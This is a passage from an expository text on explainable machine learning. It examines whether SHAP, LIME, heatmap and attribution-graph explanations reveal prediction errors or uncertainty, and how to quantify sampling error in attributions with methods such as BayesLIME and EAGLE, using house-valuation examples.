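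Inputs unlike the training data raise a similar problem. A classifier trained on flats of 40 to 120 square metres might add 0.02 to the log-odds of a quick sale for each square metre. If someone enters a converted warehouse 500 square metres larger than the average flat, floor area gets a share of 10, and the predicted probability is above 99.9% unless other features lower it substantially. The training data contain no sale of a comparable building, but the shares add up as exactly as they would for an ordinary flat.

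Even a classifier that is well calibrated on flats could do this, because its probabilities cover only part of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats class probabilities as representing aleatoric uncertainty, which is high where the classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty, which is the main problem with the warehouse, has to be estimated separately.

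*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) presents separate estimators for uncertainty from noisy outcomes and uncertainty from having few training cases nearby. Floor area could receive an attribution of 10 in either case. Attributions tend to be unstable for unusual inputs, according to earlier work that *RoSHAP* (2026) cites, but a reader cannot detect this instability from a single attribution.

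### Patterns that look like confidence

Large shares are easy to mistake for certainty, as if the model had strong reasons for its prediction. In simple linear regression the relation runs the other way. The prediction interval around the fitted line extends on each side by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of past sales, s the standard deviation of the errors around the line, x the floor area of the new house and x̄ the average floor area. The factor t depends on the confidence level and on n. The distance x − x̄ appears here and also in the share of floor area, which is the slope times x − x̄. So as a house gets further from the average, its share and its interval both grow.

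Suppose the agency fits a line with a slope of 1 to 25 sales, with s = 24 and floor areas that have a standard deviation of 30. For a 90% interval, t is about 1.71. A house of average size gets a share of zero and an interval of ±42, while one 150 square metres larger gets a share of 150 and an interval of ±59. Even ±59 is optimistic, because the formula assumes the line stays straight far beyond the houses in the data.

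There is some evidence that attributions are related to uncertainty. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 50 cases with low epistemic uncertainty and 50 with high. In each case, it replaced up to five of the features that SHAP ranked highest with their medians in the training data. The predictions moved much more in the low-uncertainty cases, which suggests that the top-ranked features mattered more to the model there. Some of the difference might arise because confident predictions are more extreme and have further to move. The paper formed the groups with a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so the result does not show that a user could have formed them from the size of the attributions.

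A prediction is not more reliable just because all the features push it in the same direction, since their shares are parts of a single model's output. Suppose a linear model uses floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet, and gives each version half the weight. A house 50 square metres larger than average then gets two shares of 25 instead of one share of 50. This adds another feature pushing in the same direction, but the prediction and its likely error stay the same.

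Attributions with opposite signs do not imply that a prediction is uncertain either. Under a fixed taxi tariff, a long ride might add 9 to the average fare while a voucher takes 9 off. The two attributions cancel out, but the tariff still determines the fare exactly.

Conflict between features affects a calibrated classifier's probability only through the sum of their attributions. If the base value is a log-odds of 0, attributions of +3 and −1 add up to 2, and so do attributions of +1 and +1. The probability is 88% in both cases, although the features conflict in the first and agree in the second.

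The remainder between a SHAP explanation and the prediction should be zero for every house, so a small remainder does not show that a valuation is accurate. The SHAP software can check that the remainder is zero, which is a useful test for mistakes in the computation.

LIME's remainder varies from house to house but, like R², it measures only how well the surrogate fits the model. Suppose prices level off for very large houses but the agency's model is a straight line. A linear surrogate that uses the actual floor area can copy the model perfectly, and the model will still overvalue mansions. A decision tree might value the same mansions well but leave a larger remainder, because the tree's output changes in steps. A jagged model can also indicate overfitting, so for some models a large remainder may accompany large errors. The agency would need sale prices to find out whether this is true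 of its own model.

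## Can attributions help to detect wrong predictions?

An attribution can expose a wrong prediction to someone who has information that the model lacks, like the house buyer who knew about the unheated attic. Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for LIME on situations like this. They offered explanations as a solution to the problem of "trusting a prediction" enough to act on it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. If the patient's ID number were at the top, she would know that something had gone wrong.

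### Reliance on bad features

To test the idea, Ribeiro and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. A simulated user, who knew which features were untrustworthy, then judged each prediction from its explanation alone. With LIME, the user subtracted those features' contributions from the surrogate model's output and distrusted the classifier's prediction if this changed the surrogate's predicted class. The user judged trustworthiness more accurately with LIME than with three other explanation methods, for every classifier and both kinds of review.

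The standard doesn't involve the reviewer's opinion, so the test measures reliance on untrustworthy features, not the chance of error. Suppose "Spielberg" is an untrustworthy word. A classifier calls one review positive because "Spielberg" adds 2 to its score and "slow" subtracts only 1. Removing "Spielberg" changes the prediction, so the prediction counts as untrustworthy, but the reviewer may well have loved the film. The classifier calls another review positive because of the word "superb", which the reviewer meant sarcastically. That prediction is wrong, but it counts as trustworthy because it doesn't rely on any untrustworthy words.

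Ribeiro and colleagues also chose the bad features at random, so those features were no more likely than the others to mislead the classifier. Predictions that change easily are probably wrong more often, because many of them are close to the decision threshold, but the classifier's probability would already show that.

### Snow and newsgroup headers

Other experiments in the LIME paper involve true outcomes, although they concern whole models. In one, people chose between two classifiers that sort texts into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned from newsgroup posts, including their headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The second had learned from the same posts after the researchers removed many such words. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages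 about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion. They saw explanations of at most six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. In a follow-up, other crowd workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to them. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes per chain of participants and made the worse classifier much more accurate on the web pages. This is good evidence that people can use explanations to find a flaw that held-out accuracy doesn't show. But even the better classifier in the first experiment was wrong about 31% of the web pages, and nobody asked the participants to identify them.

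The best-known experiment is about wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

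| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students learned something important about the classifier, which is that it relied on the background. But it did so in all ten photographs, including the eight it got right, so this reliance does not separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. How often the classifier fails depends on where people use it, as with the valuation model in the two towns. For example, in a village where huskies pull sleds all winter, it will call nearly every husky a wolf.

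The study also had no comparison group, and some students might have thought of snow on a second look at the photographs even without explanations. It didn't include a good classifier either, so nobody knows whether the students would have lost trust in one if its explanations had happened to highlight snow.

Some attribution methods can help to detect wrong predictions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs to which they had added a watermark. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, and the networks learned to rely on it. Their AUROC (here, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark was equally common in both classes. In the other versions, the watermark was either equally common in both classes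 or absent during training, so it did not help the networks tell cats from dogs.

Five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in a test photograph explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training explained at most 3%. A user who saw the highlighted watermark could easily reject a network that had never learned to use it as a clue. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, which hides patches of the image and might do better. Their result is still a reason to hide the suspicious feature and rerun the model before drawing conclusions from a heatmap.

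### Learning from 500 labelled answers

A second model might also supply the missing information. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained one to predict from LIME or SHAP values whether the first model's answer was right. The first model finds answers to questions in a passage of text. It had learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and they applied it to three other datasets on which it makes many more mistakes. SQuAD-Adv adds a sentence designed to mislead at the end of each passage, TriviaQA uses text from the web, and many questions in HotpotQA require several steps of reasoning.

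The method adds up the attributions of words of the same kind, such as all proper nouns in the question or all verbs in the passage. If the question is which river flows through Vienna, and the added sentence names the river that flows through Prague, a model that gives little weight to "Vienna" may pick the wrong river. A low total for proper nouns in the question is therefore a warning sign. To learn such rules from data, Ye and Durrett recorded whether the model correctly answered each of 500 questions from the new dataset, then trained a random forest to predict this from the totals and some simpler features. They call the forest a calibrator, but they judged it mainly by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, not by whether its probabilities match observed frequencies.

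They then ranked the remaining questions by the forest's score and let the model answer only the top 10%, 20% and so on. At each point they measured the average F1, which is the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones. The area under the resulting curve summarizes how well the ranking puts good answers first:

| Ranking based on | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
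| The model's own probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Forest without explanations | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Forest with SHAP values | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Forest with LIME values | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The forest without explanations used the same 500 labels and the same kinds of simpler features, so the difference between it and the other forests is due to the attributions. The difference is large on SQuAD-Adv. When the model answered only the top quarter of the questions, its average F1 was 92.3 with LIME values and 82.9 without. On the two more natural datasets, LIME values added only 1.1 and 1.6 points to the area, but these gains were consistent over 20 random splits of the data.

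Attributions do contain information about errors, but it can only be used with the 500 records of right and wrong answers. If those records were shuffled, the forest would learn nothing useful. What it learns may also apply to only one kind of data. A forest trained with LIME values on SQuAD-Adv scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, both worse than the model's own probability. Forests transferred better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and those trained on either dataset beat the model's own probability on the other.

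Ye and Durrett also used the 500 labels to train the question-answering model further. When they then ranked its answers by the model's own probabilities, the areas were 92.7, 77.6 and 82.5. That is better than the forest with LIME values on two of the three datasets, partly because the model itself improves. The forest is most useful when a company offers the model only as a service and outsiders cannot retrain it. Even then, LIME and SHAP have to run the model many times for each question, which is expensive if the company charges per query.

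Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, pointed out that adding up attributions by part of speech discards the meaning of the words. They gave the forest a numerical summary of what the most important words mean, and also trained the question-answering model on extra questions written by language models. The combination predicted errors better overall than the original method. However, the extra questions improved accuracy by about 5% even for a forest given only the model's probability, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

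### Error detectors for language models

Work since 2025 has mostly replaced LIME and SHAP with attributions computed from a language model's internals. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to detect hallucinations, which they define as content that conflicts with the documents the model was given. They divide the probability of each word (strictly, each token) among seven sources, including the documents, the user's question and the knowledge stored in the network. Then, much as Ye and Durrett did, they add up the shares by part of speech. A response is more likely to be a hallucination if, for instance, the documents contributed little to its nouns. They report state-of-the-art detection on five models. The seven shares add up to the word's probability, so the detector also receives the model's confidence, which may explain some of its success.

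Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to find wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. For each step they computed an attribution graph, a map of which internal components influenced which others and how strongly. On arithmetic problems the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On school maths word problems, the figures were 0.70 and 0.63. A threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps in these word problems would also flag 80% of the correct ones.

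The graphs sometimes showed what had gone wrong. In computing 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a single component associated with multiplication, switched it off, and got the correct answer, 147. This diagnosis is much more specific than a low confidence score. But the method takes too much computation for routine checking, and it needs labelled mistakes from the same kind of problem. A classifier trained on the arithmetic problems scored only 0.57 on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 0.46 on logic problems, which is worse than guessing.

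Two studies also compare the attribution graphs of right and wrong outputs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) used 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset, and found that the graphs of correct answers were deeper and more densely connected. *CodeCircuit* (2026) found a good deal of overlap between the graphs of correct and incorrect computer code, and suggests that many failures are near misses whose graphs resemble those of valid code.

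These detectors take many numbers from each graph and learn from labelled mistakes which patterns matter. A simpler approach assumes that a good explanation points to the relevant part of the input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this on questions that require a chain of several facts. The attributions concentrated on the correct chain nearly equally whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and the degree of concentration did not help to predict errors. The model could evidently focus on the right facts and still answer incorrectly.

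### Heatmaps at a new hospital

Heatmaps are used in medicine on the same assumption: a doctor is supposed to notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

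Chapagai and colleagues scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If the chest region fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the score is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. They measured how well this score separated correct reports from false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for one of the networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and a value below 0.5 means that false alarms tended to have more plausible heatmaps than correct reports. Grad-CAM is a heatmap method for neural networks. The LIME and SHAP figures come from samples of up to 500 X-rays per site.

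| Signal | Training hospital | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| LIME heatmap | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SHAP heatmap | 0.45 | 0.56 |

At the training hospital, the heatmaps did not help to detect wrong predictions. In Hanoi they helped somewhat, but less than confidence did. At Stanford, the LIME score was 0.41, so a plausible heatmap was a slight sign that the prediction was wrong. For the other network, LIME and SHAP heatmaps performed close to guessing at every site. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from something in the image that looks like disease, and this is usually in the chest, as real disease is.

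A heatmap could still be useful in combination with confidence. To test this, the researchers used labelled cases from the training hospital to build an error detector from two measures of confidence, then added the Grad-CAM score. The results rule out an improvement in AUROC of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For the network in the table, adding the score made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, reported findings with plausible heatmaps were slightly more likely to be false alarms, so the detector learned to treat a plausible heatmap as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed, probably in large part because the network reported a different mix of findings there.

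The study tested only one way of summarizing a heatmap, and others might detect wrong predictions better. Disagreement between explanation methods, for example, was large but has not been tested as a warning sign. The study also did not test whether radiologists can get more information from a heatmap than a formula can.

Labels from the new hospitals helped a little. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector at each site, heatmaps improved the detection of missed findings outside the training hospital by up to 0.05, but still did not improve the detection of false alarms. The researchers think hospitals should instead use these labels to adjust the network's thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, the network in the table caught under 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well, with an AUROC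 of 0.83, so the problem was mostly that its threshold no longer fitted.

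## How precise are the attribution numbers?

Attributions can have errors of their own, even when the model and the input stay fixed. With only two features, SHAP gives floor area 57.5 on every run. With 20, the software would try only a random sample of the feature sets, and one run might give floor area 56 and the next 59. LIME's coefficients vary too, because its perturbations are random. Sampling error is the difference between such a result and the one that unlimited sampling would give. (Retraining the model would also change the numbers, but that is a separate source of variation.)

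### Running the same explanation again

The simplest way to see sampling error is to repeat the explanation with a different random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did this for a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each run used 1,500 sampled feature sets for Kernel SHAP and 5,000 perturbations for LIME. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means that both runs ranked the 12 features in the same order of importance. For a typical person, the top three features were the same each time.

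Patel then used the differences between reruns to judge whether changing the input affected the attributions. In six versions of the experiment, the model received the midpoint of an age band instead of a person's exact age. In all six, Kernel SHAP's attribution for age typically changed by more than it did between two ordinary runs. LIME's did so in only two. Someone who ran LIME once before and once after the change would have seen some difference every time, and could easily have mistaken noise for an effect.

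Attributions are much noisier for some cases than for others. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) reports repeated explanations of two classifiers, one trained on records of diabetes patients and one on artificial data. With LIME, about 69% of the diabetes cases and 28% of the artificial ones got nearly the same ranking of features on every run, while the rankings for the rest varied noticeably. A feature's attribution had almost no correlation with how much that attribution varied (0.13 and 0.01 on the two datasets), so a user can't assume that the largest numbers in an explanation are the steadiest.

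### Steady but about the wrong neighbourhood

Reruns can agree without telling the user what they want to know. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and within each region only three of the eight features affected the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point in each region, and ran LIME 100 times per point, recording the three features it selected each time.

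The selected features varied between runs, but LIME clearly favoured the first three, which the tree uses to divide the data into regions. In three of the six regions, these obscured the features that mattered locally. For a point in one of those three regions, Zhang and colleagues then shrank the neighbourhood by cutting the standard deviation of the perturbations to a tenth, and LIME selected the three local features. The smaller neighbourhood also helped with a second model, based on gradient boosting, but LIME still selected one of the dividing features.

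Suppose a house valuation model treats each school district separately. If LIME's perturbations cover the whole city, the district will dominate the explanation. If they cover only similar houses in the same district, floor area might dominate. Neither explanation is wrong, because each describes the model's behavior over a different range of houses. Using more perturbations only makes the attributions more precise for the range that LIME's settings define.

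For this reason I'd put it more cautiously than Zhang and colleagues do when they discuss COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending.

Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS recidivism risk score and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same features, including race, age and number of prior offences, came up nearly every time, which was partly why they considered the explanations trustworthy. Consistency between runs rules out a large sampling error, but it doesn't show that the neighbourhood LIME sampled from was sensible.

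### What SHAP samples

SHAP values can have sampling error if the method tries only some of the feature sets or averages over only some of the houses that could serve as background data.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error from trying only some feature sets. They derived a version of Kernel SHAP that is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals the exact Shapley values, and proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled sets. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many sets. The original Kernel SHAP is harder to analyse, but in 250 runs on a census prediction it had negligible bias and lower variance, so they recommend it in practice. They also found that both versions converge faster when the software tries the complement of each set it samples. If it samples floor area and age, for example,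 it also tries every feature except those two.

The error from feature sets disappears once the software has evaluated every set. Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* that the Shapley values then have no variance left, provided that the way of calculating each set's value stays fixed. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the sets already tried, doesn't account for this. For the house, it could give a nonzero error for 57.5 even though the agency has used all four sets.

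Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, dealt with the background data. They showed that a SHAP attribution (in its marginal version) is an average of simpler attributions, each of which compares the input with a single reference input. Suppose the background data consist of just two houses, which the model values at 300 and 260:

| Reference house | Gap to 350 | Share of floor area | Share of age |
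|---|---|---|---|
| Valued at 300 | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Valued at 260 | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| Average: 280 | 70 | 57.5 | 12.5 |

With a random sample of N reference houses, the familiar formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. The 95% confidence interval for a feature's share is

mean share ± 1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of that feature's share across the sampled references. If floor area's share has a standard deviation of 50 and the agency samples 100 houses, the interval is 57.5 ± 9.8, or 47.7 to 67.3. It is an interval for the average share over the whole population of reference houses. If the agency only wants to compare the house with those particular 100, there is nothing left to estimate.

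For models with many features, the same formula can cover both sources of error. For each draw, the software picks a random reference and a random order of the features, then reveals the features in that order and records what each one adds. The spread of these results reflects both choices. The formula works as long as the two choices are independent and the estimate from each draw is unbiased.

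The intervals can be wide. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 references, the time of day got an attribution of −10, with an interval of −36 to 15, and whether it was a working day got 8, with an interval of −1 to 12. Both intervals included zero, so even the signs of the attributions were uncertain. With the whole test set as references, the intervals narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1 for the time of day and between 0.6 and 2.0 for the working day. The official Kernel SHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100 references, so 100 was not an unusually small number.

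A feature's share can also vary widely between references even when its average is precise. The interval from −36 to 15 implies that the time of day's share had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. This share averaged only about 3 rentals over all the references, but it was the largest, ignoring signs, in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. The time of day presumably added a lot in comparisons with the middle of the night and subtracted a lot in comparisons with rush hour.

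The interval does not account for the choice of comparison population. In another example, Merrick and Taly explained why a model rejected a loan application from someone with a high income. Income and the debt-to-income ratio each got a share of 0.00 when the application was compared with all applications, but 0.02 and 0.03 when it was compared with accepted applications only. Both results were precise, with 95% intervals no wider than ±0.0007, but the applicant would probably care more about the comparison with accepted applications.

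Sampling error can change the ranking of features as well as their attribution values. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) develops tests of whether it could have done so. At an error level of 5%, the tests could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs in one experiment, although in the best case they confirmed the order of the top six.

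### Credible intervals from a Bayesian regression

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put the uncertainty into the regression that LIME and Kernel SHAP already run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, return a credible interval for each attribution. They assume that the model's output for a perturbation z is

f(z) = φ · z + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z).

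Here φ is the list of attributions, and φ · z adds up the attributions of the features present in z. The error term ε is whatever the linear surrogate misses, and π(z) is the weight of the perturbation. A perturbation close to the input has a high weight and its error term has a small variance, so the surrogate has to fit it closely.

The agency's model, f, is deterministic, so it always gives the same value for the same row. The method treats the model's departures from a straight line as random noise, which is an approximation.

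A Bayesian analysis also needs priors. Slack and colleagues give each attribution a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ², and choose a prior for σ² so weak that it has almost no effect. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed outputs gives a posterior for φ that is proportional to

exp(−[Σ π(z)(f(z) − φ · z)² + φ · φ] / 2σ²)

The sum is the LIME loss again, and φ · φ is a small penalty on large attributions that comes from the prior. The expression is largest where the bracket is smallest, so the most probable attributions are the ones that a weighted regression with this penalty would give. Because the bracket is quadratic in φ, the posterior is a normal distribution around those values. Its mean and covariance are

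φ̂ = V ZᵀΠy and σ²V, with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

where Z has one row of ones and zeros per perturbation, Π holds the weights on its diagonal, y lists the model's outputs and I is the identity matrix. As perturbations accumulate, ZᵀΠZ grows, V shrinks and the intervals narrow.

Since σ² is unknown, the method estimates it with s², which is essentially the surrogate's average weighted squared error. Allowing for the uncertainty in σ² gives a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one, but the two are nearly the same with a hundred or more perturbations. The 95% credible interval for feature i's attribution is therefore roughly φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 × √(s²Vᵢᵢ). BayesSHAP works the same way, with Kernel SHAP's weights instead of LIME's.

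The method also gives a separate posterior for ε, which is a t distribution centred on zero. Slack and colleagues use its height at zero to score the explanation. The score is high when the surrogate fits the model closely, so its role is similar to that of LIME's R². An explanation can have narrow intervals but a poor score if the software has drawn many perturbations in a region where the model bends sharply.

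### How many perturbations are enough?

The posterior makes it possible to estimate how many more perturbations an explanation needs. Suppose each feature is present in a random half of the perturbations. A variable that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of an attribution after N perturbations is about 4s²/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. A user who wants a 95% interval of size W sets this variance equal to (W/1.96)² and solves for N. After S perturbations, the number still needed is

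G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/1.96)²] − S

Take a squared error of 0.2, an average weight of 0.5, W = 0.1 and 200 perturbations so far:

1. W/1.96 is 0.0510, and its square is 0.00260.
2. Multiplying by the average weight of 0.5 gives 0.00130.
3. Dividing 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 by this gives about 615 perturbations in total.
4. Subtracting the 200 already drawn leaves about 415.

In this formula, W is the distance from the centre of the interval to either end, because W/1.96 equals one standard deviation, although Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval. With the 415 extra perturbations, an attribution of 0.30, for example, has an interval from 0.20 to 0.40. For a total width of 0.1, the user has to enter W = 0.05, which raises the total number of perturbations to about 2,459 and the number still needed to about 2,259.

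A squared error of 0.2 is a very poor fit for a model whose outputs are probabilities. With an error of 0.02, the formula gives only 61 perturbations in total, so the first 200 would have been more than enough. In practice, the estimates for images of the handwritten digit 4 ranged from 200 to 5,000 perturbations at the loosest setting that Slack and colleagues tried, and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter settings. A fixed default therefore uses too many perturbations for some images and too few for others.

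*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* tested the intervals by running BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with 100 perturbations and counting how often the 95% intervals contained the attributions from a run with 10,000. Coverage was between 91% and 97% for BayesLIME and between 88% and 98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset. This is good for so few perturbations, but it depends on the weak prior. With a strong prior that the surrogate's error was tiny, coverage fell to 72% in one test.

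### Choosing perturbations instead of drawing them blindly

Slack and colleagues also used the posterior for focused sampling, which favours perturbations where the surrogate's estimate of the model's output is most uncertain. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, explanation quality levelled off after a couple of hundred queries to the model, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. Overall, they report up to a twofold speed-up.

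The paper also reports that explanations from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than those from LIME and SHAP, meaning that they changed less when the input changed slightly. The gain was significant in every comparison except the one for BayesSHAP on a dataset of German loan applications. The likely cause is focused sampling, which the Bayesian methods used in this test. The credible intervals can't be the cause, because BayesLIME's central estimates match LIME's when both use the same perturbations and weights.

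Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, noticed that focused sampling ignores how close a candidate is to the input. It can spend queries on distant perturbations that then count for little in the regression. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian regression but chooses the perturbation with the largest value of

π(z) × zᵀVz

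The factor zᵀVz measures how uncertain the surrogate still is about z, and π(z) is the weight of z. Suppose a distant candidate has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, and a nearby one has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8. Focused sampling favours the distant candidate because its uncertainty is higher. EAGLE chooses the candidate with the largest product of uncertainty and weight, which is the nearby one, at 0.16 against 0.05. Chugh and colleagues prove that, when choosing one perturbation at a time, this rule gives the largest expected gain in information about the attributions.

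A comparison of EAGLE with eight other methods used 500 queries per explanation and 50 cases from each of six datasets. The table shows how much the top five features overlapped between runs. A score of 1 means that every run had the same top five, and two runs that share four of the five score 0.67. Tilia replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree, and GLIME draws its perturbations only from close to the input.

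| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | Tilia | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

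EAGLE was the most stable on four of the six datasets. BayesLIME did no better than plain LIME on the four tabular ones. This need not contradict the 53% improvement, because the two papers measure different things. One changes the input slightly, while the other repeats the explanation of the same input.

Chugh and colleagues also report that EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match what BayesLIME achieved with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. They measured how far the joint uncertainty about all the attributions, calculated from V, had shrunk. EAGLE is designed to reduce a similar quantity. V depends only on the chosen perturbations and their weights, so the measure does not reflect how well the surrogate fits the model. The overlap between runs is more convincing evidence.

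EAGLE makes more sense when each query is slow or expensive, as with a large network or a paid service. With 500 queries on COMPAS, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. If the model runs quickly, plain LIME could use tens of thousands of perturbations in the time EAGLE takes to choose 500. Even with EAGLE, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many queries, according to Chugh and colleagues' bound.

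### The limit of endless sampling

Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of perturbations grows without limit, the credible intervals shrink to zero and the attributions converge to what they call the true feature importances. "True" here means the values that the same method, with the same weights and the same kind of perturbations, gives in the limit.

As the number of samples grows, the error term settles at the size of the mismatch between the surrogate and the model, not at zero. For the house with only floor area known, the SHAP surrogate and the model differ by 7.5 however many samples are drawn. That gap doesn't depend on sale prices either.

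Uncertainty about the sale price therefore stays where it was. The agency can see this by increasing the number of reference houses in Merrick and Taly's interval, again with a standard deviation of 50. For simplicity, the estimate is 57.5 each time:

| Reference houses | 95% interval for floor area's share | 90% prediction interval, first town | 90% prediction interval, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
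| 100 | 47.7 to 67.3 | 310 to 390 | 251 to 449 |
| 10,000 | 56.5 to 58.5 | 310 to 390 | 251 to 449 |
| 1,000,000 | 57.4 to 57.6 | 310 to 390 | 251 to 449 |

A buyer who sees "57.5 ± 0.1" beside a valuation of 350 could wrongly conclude that the valuation is nearly as exact.

It is also a mistake to treat wide intervals around the attributions as evidence that the prediction is unreliable. Under the fixed taxi tariff from the earlier example, a model can predict every fare exactly. If the tariff has thresholds and surcharges, an explanation from 50 perturbations could still have wide intervals. Drawing more perturbations could narrow them, but it wouldn't change the accuracy of the predicted fare.

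### Uncertainty near a complicated boundary

Even without sampling error, some explanations can change sharply between similar inputs. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake. A classifier makes the same prediction for both, but its decision boundary, the line between "ill" and "healthy", is so jagged that cholesterol comes out as the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other. Each explanation may describe the model exactly at that point, but a doctor who applied one patient's explanation to the other would be misled.

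Their method, GPEC, estimates how much the explanations of other cases reveal about the explanation of a new one. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and gives a variance for the prediction. The usual choice is to treat two cases as similar when their features are close. GPEC also looks at the decision boundary near them:

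1. It finds a sample of points on the boundary.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of points along the boundary. If the boundary is straight, this is the ordinary distance. If it winds, the distance is longer.
3. It converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−λd), where λ sets how fast similarity falls.
4. It defines the similarity of two cases as a weighted average of these values, giving most weight to boundary points near each case.

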